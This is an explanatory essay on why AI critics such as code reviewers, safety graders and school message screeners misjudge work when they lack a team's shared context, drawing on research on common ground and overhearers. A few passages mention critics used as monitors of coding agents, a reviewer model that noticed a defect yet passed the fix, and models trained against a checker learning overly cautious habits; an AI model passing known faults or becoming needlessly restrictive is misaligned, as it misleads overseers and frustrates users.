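# AI critics that cannot see the context shared by those they judge

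## What an AI critic sees and what it does not

An AI critic is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that examines the work or conduct of a person or another model and reports faults. Companies use AI critics to review code, grade chatbots' answers and screen messages. The people being judged often share knowledge that the critic cannot access, such as a decision from last week's meeting, how the rest of the codebase works, or an old joke between friends. Without that knowledge, the critic can report faults that don't exist or miss real ones.

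Suppose Ruth, a programmer at a company that handles invoices, deletes six lines of code that checked whether the person requesting an invoice had permission to read it. Two weeks earlier, her team set up a gateway, a separate service that every request must pass through and that does the same check, so the six lines are now redundant. Ruth and her colleague Owen agreed on a call that she would remove them. She titles the change "clean up invoice code" and submits it. An AI critic receives the change as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed with a little of the surrounding code, and reports that any customer can now read any other customer's invoices. The report goes to Hanna, who decides what goes into the next release.

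This report is sensible given what the critic can see. At a company without the gateway, the same diff would open a serious security hole, and no critic, however clever, could tell from the diff alone which company it was reviewing.

This case involves three parties: the people judged (Ruth, along with Owen, who knows what she knows), the critic, and the recipient of the critique (Hanna). One person can fill two roles, as when Ruth runs the critic on her own code before submitting it.

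The critic may lack what the people it judges know. How much harm this does depends on what Hanna, its user, knows. If she sat in on the gateway meeting, she dismisses the flag in a few seconds and trusts the tool slightly less next time. If she didn't, she may hold up the release or tell Ruth to put the old check back. The critic may also lack what Hanna knows. Suppose she has heard that the gateway isn't running yet for European customers, but Ruth and Owen haven't. A critic given information about the gateway but not the delay would wrongly pass the change. A critic given only the diff would flag it, and would be right by luck because it has neither fact.

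### Counting the errors

A flag is a critic's report that something is wrong. A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on something sound. A false negative, or missed fault, is a real fault that the critic does not flag. The table gives invented counts for a critic that reviewed 200 code changes.

| | Really faulty | Really sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Passed | 4 | 156 | 160 |
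| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of faulty items that the critic flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty, 20 out of 200, or 10%.

The base rate of faults affects a critic's precision more than people tend to expect. If the same critic reviews 2,000 changes of which only 20 are faulty, with the same error rates as before, it still catches 16 faults but now raises 264 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 6%.

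Raising a critic's recall usually lowers its precision, because a critic that comments more often catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its own code reviewer to get higher precision, because people stop using a checker that bothers them too often. They list misread user intentions, which is the problem Ruth has, among the sources of false alarms.

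A table like this also requires someone who knows which changes are really faulty. This is often the author of the code, who has the context but also a stake in the answer.

### Common ground

Ruth and Owen share common ground that the critic lacks. Common ground is what the parties to an exchange know, and know that they all know. If Ruth and Owen had each read about the gateway separately, with neither aware that the other had, it would not be common ground, and Ruth would have had a reason to mention it in her description of the change. She wrote "clean up" because she assumed her reader already knew. So people often don't write down the facts a critic most needs.

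*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) counts mutual beliefs and assumptions as common ground, as well as mutual knowledge, so common ground can be false. For example, Ruth and Owen may both be confident that the gateway checks every request when, because of a bug, it doesn't. In that case the outside critic is right to flag the problem, which is one reason to keep an outside critic.

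Where does common ground come from? In *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall trace it to three sources.

The first source is membership of a community. Two people who establish that they are both psychiatrists can each assume that the other knows Freud's theory of neurosis. They could be wrong if one of them isn't a psychiatrist or if not all psychiatrists know the theory. The second source is a shared scene, which Clark and Marshall call physical copresence. If Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle on it, and each sees the candle and sees the other looking, Ann can say "this candle" and Bob will know which one she means. Clark and Marshall regard this as the strongest evidence people ordinarily get. The third source is earlier conversation, or linguistic copresence. Once Ann has told Bob that she bought a candle yesterday, she can talk about "the candle"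 even though Bob has never seen it. Ann also has to assume that Bob understood her, so this evidence is normally weaker than a shared scene.

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing from large communities, so it has learned what programmers in general know, and most likely what psychiatrists know about Freud. It has much less information about a community of eight people at an invoicing company. Its information about shared scenes and earlier conversations is limited to what someone puts into its input or lets it look up, and the diff contains no trace of Ruth and Owen's call.

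*Common ground* (Clark, 1996) distinguishes inside information, the particular information that members of a community assume they all have, from outside information, which is what non-members know about the *types* of things members know. Clark, who is not a New Zealander, assumes that a New Zealander knows the name of her prime minister and the price of petrol there, though he knows neither himself. A critic reading Ruth's diff could be in much the same position. It can have the outside information that companies check permissions somewhere, and that the people on this team presumably know where, without having the inside information about the location. The critic can't decide from this whether the change is safe, but it can recognise that a deciding fact may exist outside the diff.

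### Two other causes of bad critique

Missing context does not explain every bad flag. Altered versions of Ruth's example can produce the same flag for two different reasons.

Suppose the diff had included a comment, three lines above the deletion, that the gateway now checks permissions, and the critic failed to use it. That would be weak reasoning about visible information, and extra documents wouldn't fix it. Or suppose the critic takes full account of the gateway and still objects, on the grounds that every service should do its own check in case the gateway fails, while Ruth thinks the duplicate check is clutter. Then they disagree over standards, and plenty of good engineers would side with the critic.

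To separate these cases, a reviewer can tell the same critic the missing fact, for example that the gateway checks every invoice request before the request reaches this code. If the critic then withdraws the flag, missing context was the cause. If the fact was already in the critic's input, the cause was weak reasoning. If the critic acknowledges the fact but keeps the flag on principle, the disagreement is about standards.

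The test should give the critic the missing fact but not the team's conclusion, since a model told that "the team says this is fine" may drop its objection just because the team disagrees. The critic must be the same in both runs, because switching to a stronger model would change two things at once. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so one run with the fact and one without proves little.

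The test works on a critic's passes as well as its flags. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this test, in which a model graded the safety of identical chatbot answers with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the typical score from 5 to 3 out of 7.

Most field evidence is less clean. The most useful study for separating the causes is Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, who examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI code reviewer, together with the developers' replies. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. The largest group of rejections was 7,570 false positives, and the researchers attributed these to several causes:

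| Cause of the false positive | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the code directly under review | 43.4% |
| Limited understanding of the system's design and behaviour | 43.0% |
| Could not see relevant code in other files | 10.3% |
| Unaware of the project's development process | 3.3% |

One case closely resembles Ruth's. CodeRabbit warned that some code for loading pages of results might loop forever. The developer settled the matter with a fact from another part of the system, answering that the server decides whether there is a next page, so the loop cannot run forever.

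Slightly more than half of these false positives appear to come from something outside the code under review, and the rest from misreading the code itself. I would not rely heavily on that split.

CodeRabbit works from a copy of the whole repository, so in some of the "system design" cases it may have had access to the fact but failed to find it or reason correctly from it. Nobody reran the tool with the fact supplied. The sample is also partial, since developers had replied to fewer than one in ten of the CodeRabbit comments the researchers collected.

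Disagreement over standards is also hard to separate from missing context. Lin and colleagues class 42.0% of all rejected comments as valid but at odds with the developers' own practices. Some of these are matters of taste, such as whether to condense a readable run of test code into a loop. Others seem to result from missing context. For example, CodeRabbit recommended error handling, and the developer replied that none was intended during the prototype phase. The tool might well not have made the comment if it had had that information.

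Developers' impressions support this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 32% said that AI review goes wrong at least half the time because it lacks implicit project knowledge, and 28% said the same about its lack of code or documents beyond the change. These are reports of how often developers notice a problem, not controlled tests of its cause.

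Missed faults are harder to study because a critic that passes the work leaves no comment for anyone to answer. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) offers some evidence, attributing 18% of its AI reviewer's misses to a lack of domain knowledge. One of these misses involved a messaging system that the code relied on, which had a 4-megabyte limit that nothing in the diff indicated.

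A critic may also notice a fault and still pass the change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code fixes. Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong fixes but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question, perhaps because it applied a different standard or lacked information about what the people who set the task wanted. The study did not determine which.

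### Where critics work in 2026

Code review is the most familiar setting for AI critics. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of developers had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day in October 2025, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They also treat the reviewer as a way to oversee AI agents that write code, alongside monitors that read a model's reasoning or watch its actions. Models also grade other models' answers for safety, and writers run essay drafts through tools that look for false claims and fallacies. A tool that reads an essay in pieces can flag a claim in the introduction as unsupported when the support comes in the second half.

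Message screening has the heaviest consequences for individuals. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that monitor pupils' online activity for schools. Ten reported using AI to flag activity automatically, and only six reported having a human team review what was flagged. Associated Press' *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke to classmates after friends had teased her earlier that day about her tanned complexion. The joke set off her school's surveillance software. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says she spent the night in a cell. A screener that has only the message has no information about the teasing. The teasing does not make the joke acceptable, and her mother agrees that it was wrong, but it bears on whether anyone should have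 read the joke as a threat. Fortune (2025) reports a similar arrest after Snapchat's automated detection picked up a girl's joke about school shootings on a private story and the company alerted the FBI.

In all these settings a person could, in principle, stop and ask what the critic didn't know, as Hanna can by calling Ruth. But when developers use a critic to train another model, the critic's verdicts feed into a score that shapes the model's later behaviour, often without anyone looking at the individual case. Trębacz and colleagues argue that critics for training and critics for people need different designs. A check used in training can allow more false alarms in order to catch more faults, and it can use extra information about the task so that it doesn't have to guess the developer's intent.

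How many false alarms are tolerable depends a good deal on that extra information. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but errors caused by a missing fact all go in the same direction. A model trained against a critic that has no information about gateways would have a steady incentive to leave redundant permission checks in place. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that a model optimised too heavily to satisfy its checker may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that frustrate its users.

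## How people build common ground and speak to fit their audience

Ruth titled her change "clean up invoice code" and expected that to be enough. It would have been enough for Owen, because they had already talked the change through. Psychologists have studied how people build this kind of shared understanding, mostly by recording pairs working on a task together. Their experiments help explain why notes between colleagues are hard for an outsider, human or model, to judge.

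### Presenting and accepting

People add to their common ground through a process called grounding, in which one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a recorded British conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling just before the last word. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Although Alan uttered the whole question in his first turn, he hadn't managed to ask it until Barbara was sure what she had heard.

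A listener can fail to notice that someone spoke, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words and miss what the speaker meant. In one exchange, Barbara heard the start of Alan's sentence but did not catch the end clearly. She repeated only the end, so Alan knew which part to repair.

Nods and "uh huh" count as evidence of understanding. So does a fitting reply, since Barbara's "no" makes sense only if she took Alan to be asking about a car. Continued attention counts too. If every "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" in return, the confirmations would never end, but a listener who just keeps listening confirms that she is following without adding anything that needs confirming.

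Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a listener can accept what someone has said simply by letting the conversation continue. If Ruth says she'll delete the permission check, and Owen lets her go on to the next item, both can treat the deletion as settled. Someone who read a transcript of the call later would find no line in which Owen agrees. They couldn't tell from it whether he had understood, misunderstood, or was pretending to follow, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think listeners are often under pressure to do.

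Partners in a conversation work at understanding each other only until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Someone making small talk at a party barely needs to register where a stranger lives, while someone who has to drive there needs the address. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a number that is nearly right is useless. So a vague record may have been adequate for the people who made it. Ruth and Owen needed only to agree on one deletion, so they had no reason to produce a justification that Hanna could check.

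### Twelve cards, six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs measured grounding by having eight pairs of Stanford students play a card game, adapted from a task that Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised in the 1960s. Partners sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, an angular black figure made from seven simple shapes. Many of these figures look vaguely like people, but none has a standard name. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put her own cards into that order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the experimenters shuffled the cards between rounds. Matchers put only 2% of the cards in the wrong place.

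In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure, spread over 3.7 turns. By the sixth they needed 8 words and about one turn. The simplest possible exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says "okay", accounted for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last.

One director, for example, first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round he said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to say if she didn't understand. In the third he used nearly the same words, but not as a question. From the fourth round on he called it "the ice skater", and in the sixth he said only that.

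The change from "a person" to "the person" matters as much as the drop in word count. English speakers use "a" to introduce something and "the" for something they expect the listener to identify. Directors described the figures in the first round, but from the second round on they mostly referred to them as things both partners knew.

Descriptions also shrank within rounds, because the director needed less detail to pick out a card when fewer remained. In the first round, each successive card took about 4.6 fewer words than the one before. By the sixth round, the pairs had names that worked whatever other cards were on the table, and the drop was only 0.4 words per card, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way.

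Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern by the principle of least collaborative effort. Partners try to minimise their combined work, from the moment one presents something until both accept it, rather than each searching for the shortest phrase that is sufficient by itself. A speaker may knowingly offer an inadequate phrase because fixing it with the listener's help takes less effort than perfecting it alone. One director said "the rabbit", heard a doubtful "uh", and added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down.

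Which way of building common ground takes the least effort depends on the medium. In conversation, the other person may take a long pause to mean that the speaker has finished, so people speak before they have the right words and correct themselves afterwards. In email nobody notices the pause, but a question and its answer can take a day, so a writer who wants to save both sides effort should put more into the first message. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that writers have a "distant responsibility" to make sure that readers *should* have been able to understand, without being able to check that they did.

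The principle applies only to the effort of the people taking part in the conversation. Ruth saved herself two sentences by writing "clean up", and this took Owen no extra effort. Hanna and the critic, who were not in the conversation, have to do the extra work.

Repetition probably causes some shortening by itself, and feedback from a listener causes a good deal more. *Changing Ideas about Reference*, by Clark and Bangerter, describes a 1966 experiment in which Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had some people talk to a partner who responded and others talk into a tape recorder. With a responsive partner, the average description fell from ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report no shortening with the recorder, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, summarising the same work, write only that people shortened less. The weaker version fits better with later evidence. In *Audience Design through Social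 Interaction during Group Discussion* (2013), Rogers, Fay and Maybery asked students to write descriptions of shapes for readers they never met, and these also got shorter over four rounds.

### What partners leave out of the record

Someone who had only a transcript of the sixth round would see mostly lines like "the ice skater" and "okay", with the cards ending up in the right order. They could tell that the pair succeeded, but not which figure was the ice skater. The partners spent the first round linking names to figures, and by the sixth they no longer had any reason to mention those links.

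Omissions of this kind are systematic, because partners drop a detail once the other has shown that she knows it. The better established a fact is within a team, the less reason anyone has to write it down, so reading more documents may not reveal it, as it might if people left facts out through forgetfulness. The invoicing team probably wrote a lot about the gateway while they were arguing over whether to build it. Six months later, when every change to the code depends on it, they may hardly mention it. A critic that reads only recent messages would then miss most of what the team wrote about it.

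Clark and Brennan list "reviewability" among the properties of a medium. Either partner, or a third party, can reread an email or letter later. This makes written exchanges much easier to hand to a critic than a phone call. But the writers may also have relied on a call, a shared screen or a conversation at lunch that the critic can't see.

### Names with a history

The director settled on "the ice skater" for a figure that another pair called "the ballerina". Once partners have accepted one way of seeing a thing, they tend to keep it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) named this kind of temporary agreement a conceptual pact. It covers both which object the partners mean and how they will think of it. One pair in the 1986 experiment never reached a pact about one of the figures, and the director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine gun".

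Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which Brennan and Clark tested how firmly people hold to these pacts. Some pairs worked with twelve pictures that included three different shoes, and they called one of them, for example, "the dress shoe". Other pairs, whose set included only that shoe, called it "the shoe". The experimenters then gave the first group a new set in which the dress shoe was the only shoe. Most speakers went on saying "the dress shoe", even though "the shoe" would now have been enough. The more firmly a pair had established the name, the longer they kept it, but speakers tended to drop it when they got a new partner.

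So partners sometimes include a detail that the current situation doesn't require and only their history explains. This can mislead an outsider as easily as an omission can. Someone who heard "the dress shoe" for the first time would reasonably look for another shoe. Suppose Ruth's team still calls its gateway "the second gateway" long after shutting down the first. A critic might search for the first gateway, fail to find it, and report that half of the access control is missing.

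### Speaking for a particular listener

Audience design means fitting what one says to what the intended audience knows. In *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) give the example of Anne, who mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met a dozen men, but he knows that Anne is aware of only one of those meetings, the one with Jacques, so he concludes that she means Jacques. Someone who had only a full list of the people Pierre met couldn't tell which man she meant. An outsider can therefore have more facts than the listener and still not understand, because the outsider doesn't know which facts the speaker and listener share.

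People adjust quickly to what a listener knows. Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Some partners knew the city and others didn't. They worked out almost immediately how well the other knew the city and chose between names and descriptions accordingly. Rogers and colleagues cite a simpler case from 1968, in which people gave longer and more detailed directions to someone who seemed to be from out of town.

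What happens when a speaker who has built up common ground with one person has to start again with another? Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, ran the tangram game with 96 students in groups of three. Each director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second. During the first six rounds, the second matcher was in one of four positions:

- beside the director, silent but able to see the cards and hear everything;
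- in the next room, watching the director's cards and hearing the talk over a video link, which the director knew about;
- in the same room, able to hear the talk but not see the cards;
- in another room, doing an unrelated task.

The table shows the director's average words per figure before and after the change of partner. The last column gives the share of figures the director introduced to the new partner as if they were already familiar, for example as "the ice skater" rather than "someone skating".

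| Position of the new partner during the first game | Words, last round with old partner | Words, first round with new partner | Introduced as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Watching over video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Hearing only | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
| Absent | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

Directors used 40.7 words per figure in their first round, which fell to 8.2 words with the same partner. When they got a completely new partner, they went back to long descriptions, but practice kept these about ten words shorter than in the first round. Most of the rest of the drop had depended on what they shared with their first partner.

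Partners who had only heard the earlier game did no better than those who had missed it. They got longer descriptions, though the two groups took about the same time. Hearing someone say "the ice skater" helps little without seeing the figure it refers to. An AI critic is in much the same position when it has a team's chat history but no access to the code or screens the team was discussing.

The difference between the first two rows is more surprising. Both sets of partners had seen the cards and heard every word, and the directors knew it. Yet directors took 128 seconds to complete the first round with a partner who had watched by video, compared with 70 seconds with one who had sat beside them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think that speakers trust common ground more when they have built it with someone present as a participant, even a silent one. The evidence is not overwhelming, because each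 condition had eight groups and the video groups came from a different university. The difference in time was clear, but the difference in words fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the result holds for written work, giving an AI critic every document would not lead people to write to it as they would to a teammate.

Speakers can also use common ground to hide their meaning from others. Clark and Schaefer (1987) studied partners who were trying to conceal what they were referring to from an overhearer. In an everyday example from Clark and Bangerter, June tells David, "You know who has just arrived," and David can supply the name but a bystander can't. This is a problem for message screening. Friends with an old joke use the same kind of phrase as people with something to hide, so an obscure message is weak evidence that its sender is concealing anything.

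### Does a bigger audience get a fuller explanation?

If speakers design what they say for their audience, they might explain more in a larger and more varied group, and outsiders might benefit. Nicolas Fay, Simon Garrod and Jean Carletta (2000) found that people who only overheard a group better understood what it had agreed when it had ten members than when it had five. The researchers suggested that speakers in the larger groups were taking care to cover a wider range of viewpoints.

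But people in the small groups also interrupted more and took shorter turns, and either could have made their discussions harder to follow. Fay later returned to the question with Rogers and Maybery. They first asked 100 students to describe 18 abstract shapes in writing, either for their own later use or for one, four or nine other people. Students wrote more for others than for themselves, but they wrote about as much for one reader as for nine.

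In the next experiment, 250 students used text chat in groups of two, three or five. Directors did not write longer opening descriptions of the shapes for larger groups. The descriptions averaged about 14 words in pairs, 12 in groups of three and 10 in groups of five, but these differences could be due to chance. Directors in the larger groups did write more in total during the first round, because more matchers were asking questions and offering alternatives. When 175 new students tried to match the descriptions to the shapes, the size of the original group made no difference to their success. They did better with descriptions from the live chats than with those that students had written alone.

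Identifying shapes is a much narrower task than following a group's decision, so these experiments don't overturn the earlier finding. But they cast doubt on the idea that people plan fuller messages because more people will read them, since the extra explanation came from listeners who spoke up. An author who follows the common advice to write documents "for everyone" by imagining a large readership may therefore write much the same thing as one who imagines a single reader.

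### Starting from one's own point of view

Boaz Keysar and his colleagues doubt that people track what others know as closely as the audience-design account implies. They argue that people start from their own knowledge and correct for the other person afterwards, if they notice a problem.

In the experiments in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), a listener followed a speaker's instructions to move objects, some of which only the listener could see. Suppose there are three candles, and the speaker cannot see the smallest. When the speaker says "move the small candle", the listener should choose the middle-sized one, since it is the smaller of the two that both can see. The researchers tracked listeners' eyes and found that they considered objects the speaker couldn't see when working out which one the speaker meant. They then had to use their knowledge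 of what both people could see to correct themselves.

One objection is that the hidden candle in the candle example is also the best fit for the words "small candle", so a listener's eyes might go there first even if she is keeping track of the speaker's view. Barr (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, recounts that studies by Nadig and Sedivy in 2002 and by Hanna and colleagues in 2003 found that common ground affected listeners from the earliest moments of understanding. Heller and colleagues proposed in 2016 that listeners weigh both perspectives at once, with weights that depend on the situation. Barr doubts that this fits with evidence that knowledge of common ground has little or no effect on more basic processes, such as which words come to mind. Ryskin (2014) sets out a middle position, that adults are overwhelmingly sensitive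 to other people's perspectives but still suffer interference from their own, to a degree that depends partly on memory and on the ability to suppress a first response.

These experiments concern listeners, but speakers and writers make the omissions that trouble a critic. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe a similar division among theories of speaking. In some, people plan from their own viewpoint and adjust afterwards. In others, many considerations, including the listener's needs, shape the plan from the start.

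*When do speakers take into account common ground?* (Keysar and Horton, 1996) supports the first kind. Speakers in the study appeared to use common ground when they had time, but not under time pressure. Keysar and Horton concluded that speakers make their first plan without using common ground, then check the plan against it before speaking. On the other side, research with children suggests that even five-year-olds take some account of what a listener can see. They are more likely to add a word such as "big" when the listener can also see a second object of the same type than when only the child can see it.

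The results of the chat experiment by Rogers and colleagues fit both the egocentric account and the principle of least joint effort. Directors' opening messages were about as short as the notes other students had written for themselves, which looks egocentric. But their partners were in the same room and could ask questions, so a short opening followed by repairs may have taken the least joint effort. To separate the two accounts, a researcher needs a listener who lacks the speaker's background and cannot easily make up for it.

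In *Priming and Conceptual Pacts in Overhearers' Adoption of Referring Expressions*, Behnel, Cummins and Sichelschmidt (2013) had German speakers listen to a tangram game in which an actor gave the figures unusual names that only about 8% of people chose unprompted. Each listener then became the director, playing either with someone from the first game or with a newcomer. On the audience-design account, they should have used the unusual names much more often with a partner who already knew them.

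Listeners who had seen the figures during the first game reused the names or close equivalents 50% of the time with the familiar partner and 41% of the time with the newcomer. The difference went in the direction Clark would expect but wasn't statistically significant. Listeners who had not seen the figures reused the names only about 15% of the time with either partner, which counts against the idea that people pick up vocabulary just by hearing it. The 41% is awkward for anyone who relies on audience design, because it means people who had just learned an odd name often used it with someone who had no way of knowing it.

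The two accounts make different predictions about Ruth. If Clark is right, she left out the gateway because she was writing for people who knew about it, and she would have mentioned it to a colleague who joined last week. If Keysar is right, she left it out because it was obvious to her, and she might have left it out for the new colleague too, unless she reread her description with that person in mind. She would be less likely to do that with four more changes to submit before lunch.

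This affects how useful a mistaken flag is. On Clark's account, a critic that flags the missing gateway mostly shows that it was not the intended reader. On Keysar's, the same flag may show Ruth that she left out something her new colleague would also need to be told, so it can be useful even though the code is sound. The evidence partly supports both accounts. Speakers in the partner-change experiment adjusted a great deal, so people clearly can take account of what a listener has missed. But adjusting takes time and attention, and a hurried author is likely to leave out both things her readers know and things she only assumes they know.

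In *Let's you do that*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues distinguish several views of whose job it is to close such gaps. On one view, each speaker has to work out what the other knows before saying anything. On another, which draws on the idea of least joint effort, each person only has to report what she alone knows. The second takes less work, but Ruth can follow it only if she realises that her reader hasn't heard about the gateway.

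## How well outsiders understand, and how AI models do as outsiders

If the critic had a transcript of Ruth's call with Owen along with the diff, it would have every word they said about the deletion. It might still understand the call less well than Owen did. Psychologists have measured how large this disadvantage is for people.

An overhearer is a person who hears an exchange but takes no part in it and cannot ask about it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) recounts how Clark divides overhearers into bystanders, whom the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time. A critic can be either. If Ruth knows that a critic reads the team's chat, it is a bystander, and she can write with it in mind. A critic that is given messages from before the company had a critic is an eavesdropper, because the people who wrote them had no chance to take it into account.

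### Hearing every word

In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested overhearers with the tangram game. A director described the figures to a matcher, who could answer and ask questions. An overhearer with the same figures tried to put them in the same order just by listening. At the start, the overhearers had as much in common with the director as the matchers did. Some could pause a recording of the conversation, while others had to keep up with it. One group, the "late overhearers", began listening only in round three.

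According to the summary of scores in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), matchers placed the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who listened from the beginning got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Late overhearers got only 68–73% right, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

Hearing every word wasn't enough for the overhearer because a director describes each figure only until the matcher has understood, then moves to the next one. The overhearer may understand sooner and have to wait, or need longer and fall behind. Suppose the matcher recognises the skater as soon as she hears about the two arms, and says "okay". An overhearer who sees the same figure as a ballerina might need one more detail, but the director has no reason to give it.

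This would also explain why overhearers who could pause the recording did no better than those who couldn't. Pausing gave them more time to think about a description but added no information to it.

The late overhearers had a further problem because they had missed the rounds in which the partners named the figures. They did worse than the early overhearers did in round one, when the early group had no history either but heard long descriptions. A critic that reads only a team's recent messages has the same problem.

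Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, cites later results from an online version of the game by Hawkins and colleagues. In the first round, matchers who chose a figure without replying to the director were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for those who talked first, a difference that could be due to chance. These results seem to suggest that talking back matters less. But if matchers mostly replied when the first message had left them unsure, then they did as well as the others on harder cases, which would mean that talking had helped.

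### How private is private shorthand?

Even the late overhearers placed about seven cards in ten correctly, far better than guessing. A name like "the ice skater" gives an outsider a clue, because the figure probably looks at least a little like a skater.

In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) measured how much outsiders can work out from such names. They wanted to find out whether the names in these games resemble in-group words like "rizz", which means nothing to most people outside the group, or like "roundabout", which a stranger to the term can more or less interpret.

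Researchers used chat logs from online games in which groups of two to six people had described the same twelve tangrams to each other over six rounds. Sixty new people each read 60 exchanges, drawn from many games and mixed together, and chose which of the twelve figures the players meant. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 8.3% expected from guessing.

Exchanges from the last round were only slightly harder to follow, although the researchers had expected a larger difference because the players had had time to develop private names by then. In the first group of readers, the difference could have been due to chance. In a second group of 60, who read exchanges from other games, it was small but clear. The length of a description had little or no effect on how hard it was to follow.

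The figure mattered most, because some tangrams are much easier than others to recognise from a description. Unusual wording also made a large difference. Outsiders chose the right figure more often when a description was closer in meaning to those other players had written, especially in the last round. They also tended to fail on exchanges that the original matchers had got wrong. The researchers thought of checking the wording only after seeing their first results, so that finding is exploratory, but it appeared in both groups of readers and in a computer model that did the same task.

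A critic could use this. A language model has learned from its training data how people usually describe things, so it can detect an odd phrase and be less confident in its own reading of it. This won't help with phrases that look ordinary but have a private meaning. For example, "the second gateway" sounds like a plain description, and nothing about it suggests that the first gateway no longer exists.

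Boyce and colleagues tested how much it helps to know a group's history. They picked ten games with especially private language and had 196 people each read all 72 exchanges from one game. About half read the exchanges in their original order and the rest in random order. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of choosing the right figure, and having played in the original game multiplied the odds by a further four or so. As a rough illustration, a reader who would get 60% right with the exchanges shuffled would get about 77% right in order, and about 94% as one of the players.

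The advantage of reading in order faded in the later rounds, but players kept their advantage. Part of it may have come from effort, since players may have spent more time on the task than readers.

These readers had an easier task than a critic usually has. The experimenters told them after every choice whether they were right, and the readers improved as they went along. The experimenters also left out exchanges with profane, crude or sexual language, which probably removed some of the private jokes that cause trouble in message screening.

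Boyce and colleagues cite earlier studies in which outsiders understood more when they heard descriptions in order rather than in reverse, and when all the material came from one game rather than from ten. In Clark and Schaefer's experiment, partners tried to hide their meaning from overhearers but often failed.

So outsiders can partly understand a team's shorthand. But a reviewer with 62% accuracy would mistake what people were talking about in nearly four exchanges out of ten, and would make many bad criticisms as a result, however well it reasoned about the rest.

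### AI models as overhearers

Wang and colleagues gave the overhearer's task to seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Calion Lockridge and Susan Brennan had recorded the conversations in 2001 but never published them, so the models could not have seen them in training. In the recordings, ten pairs of students played four rounds of matching pictures of baskets and four of matching pictures of dogs, and no pair misplaced a card. For each round, a model received the transcript and a numbered grid of 13 pictures, and had to list in order the ten that the director had described.

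GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. The three models with downloadable weights scored between 4% and 43%. All these models are now well out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers didn't test human overhearers on the same recordings, so we can't say exactly how far behind them the models were.

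Schober and Clark's overhearers improved as they heard more, but the models mostly didn't. No model improved reliably over the rounds with more than 30% of the student pairs. First-round conversations contain the longest descriptions, yet no model did significantly better starting with one of these than starting with a second-round conversation.

The researchers tried several changes with GPT-4o and one of the other models. Rewriting the transcripts in a more formal style made no significant difference, so hesitations and half-finished sentences were probably not the problem. Telling the models the right answers after each round didn't help either. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of a long exchange. When GPT-4o received the transcripts of all four rounds at once, its accuracy on the second, third and fourth rounds fell by 14 to 26 points. Supplying one description at a time raised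 accuracy by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons.

The results also varied widely between pairs of students. GPT-4o scored 32 points higher on one pair's first conversation about baskets than on another pair's. The researchers found that the number of words or turns did not explain such differences. If critics' results vary in the same way, a company that tests a critic on one team's records can't assume that it will understand another team equally well.

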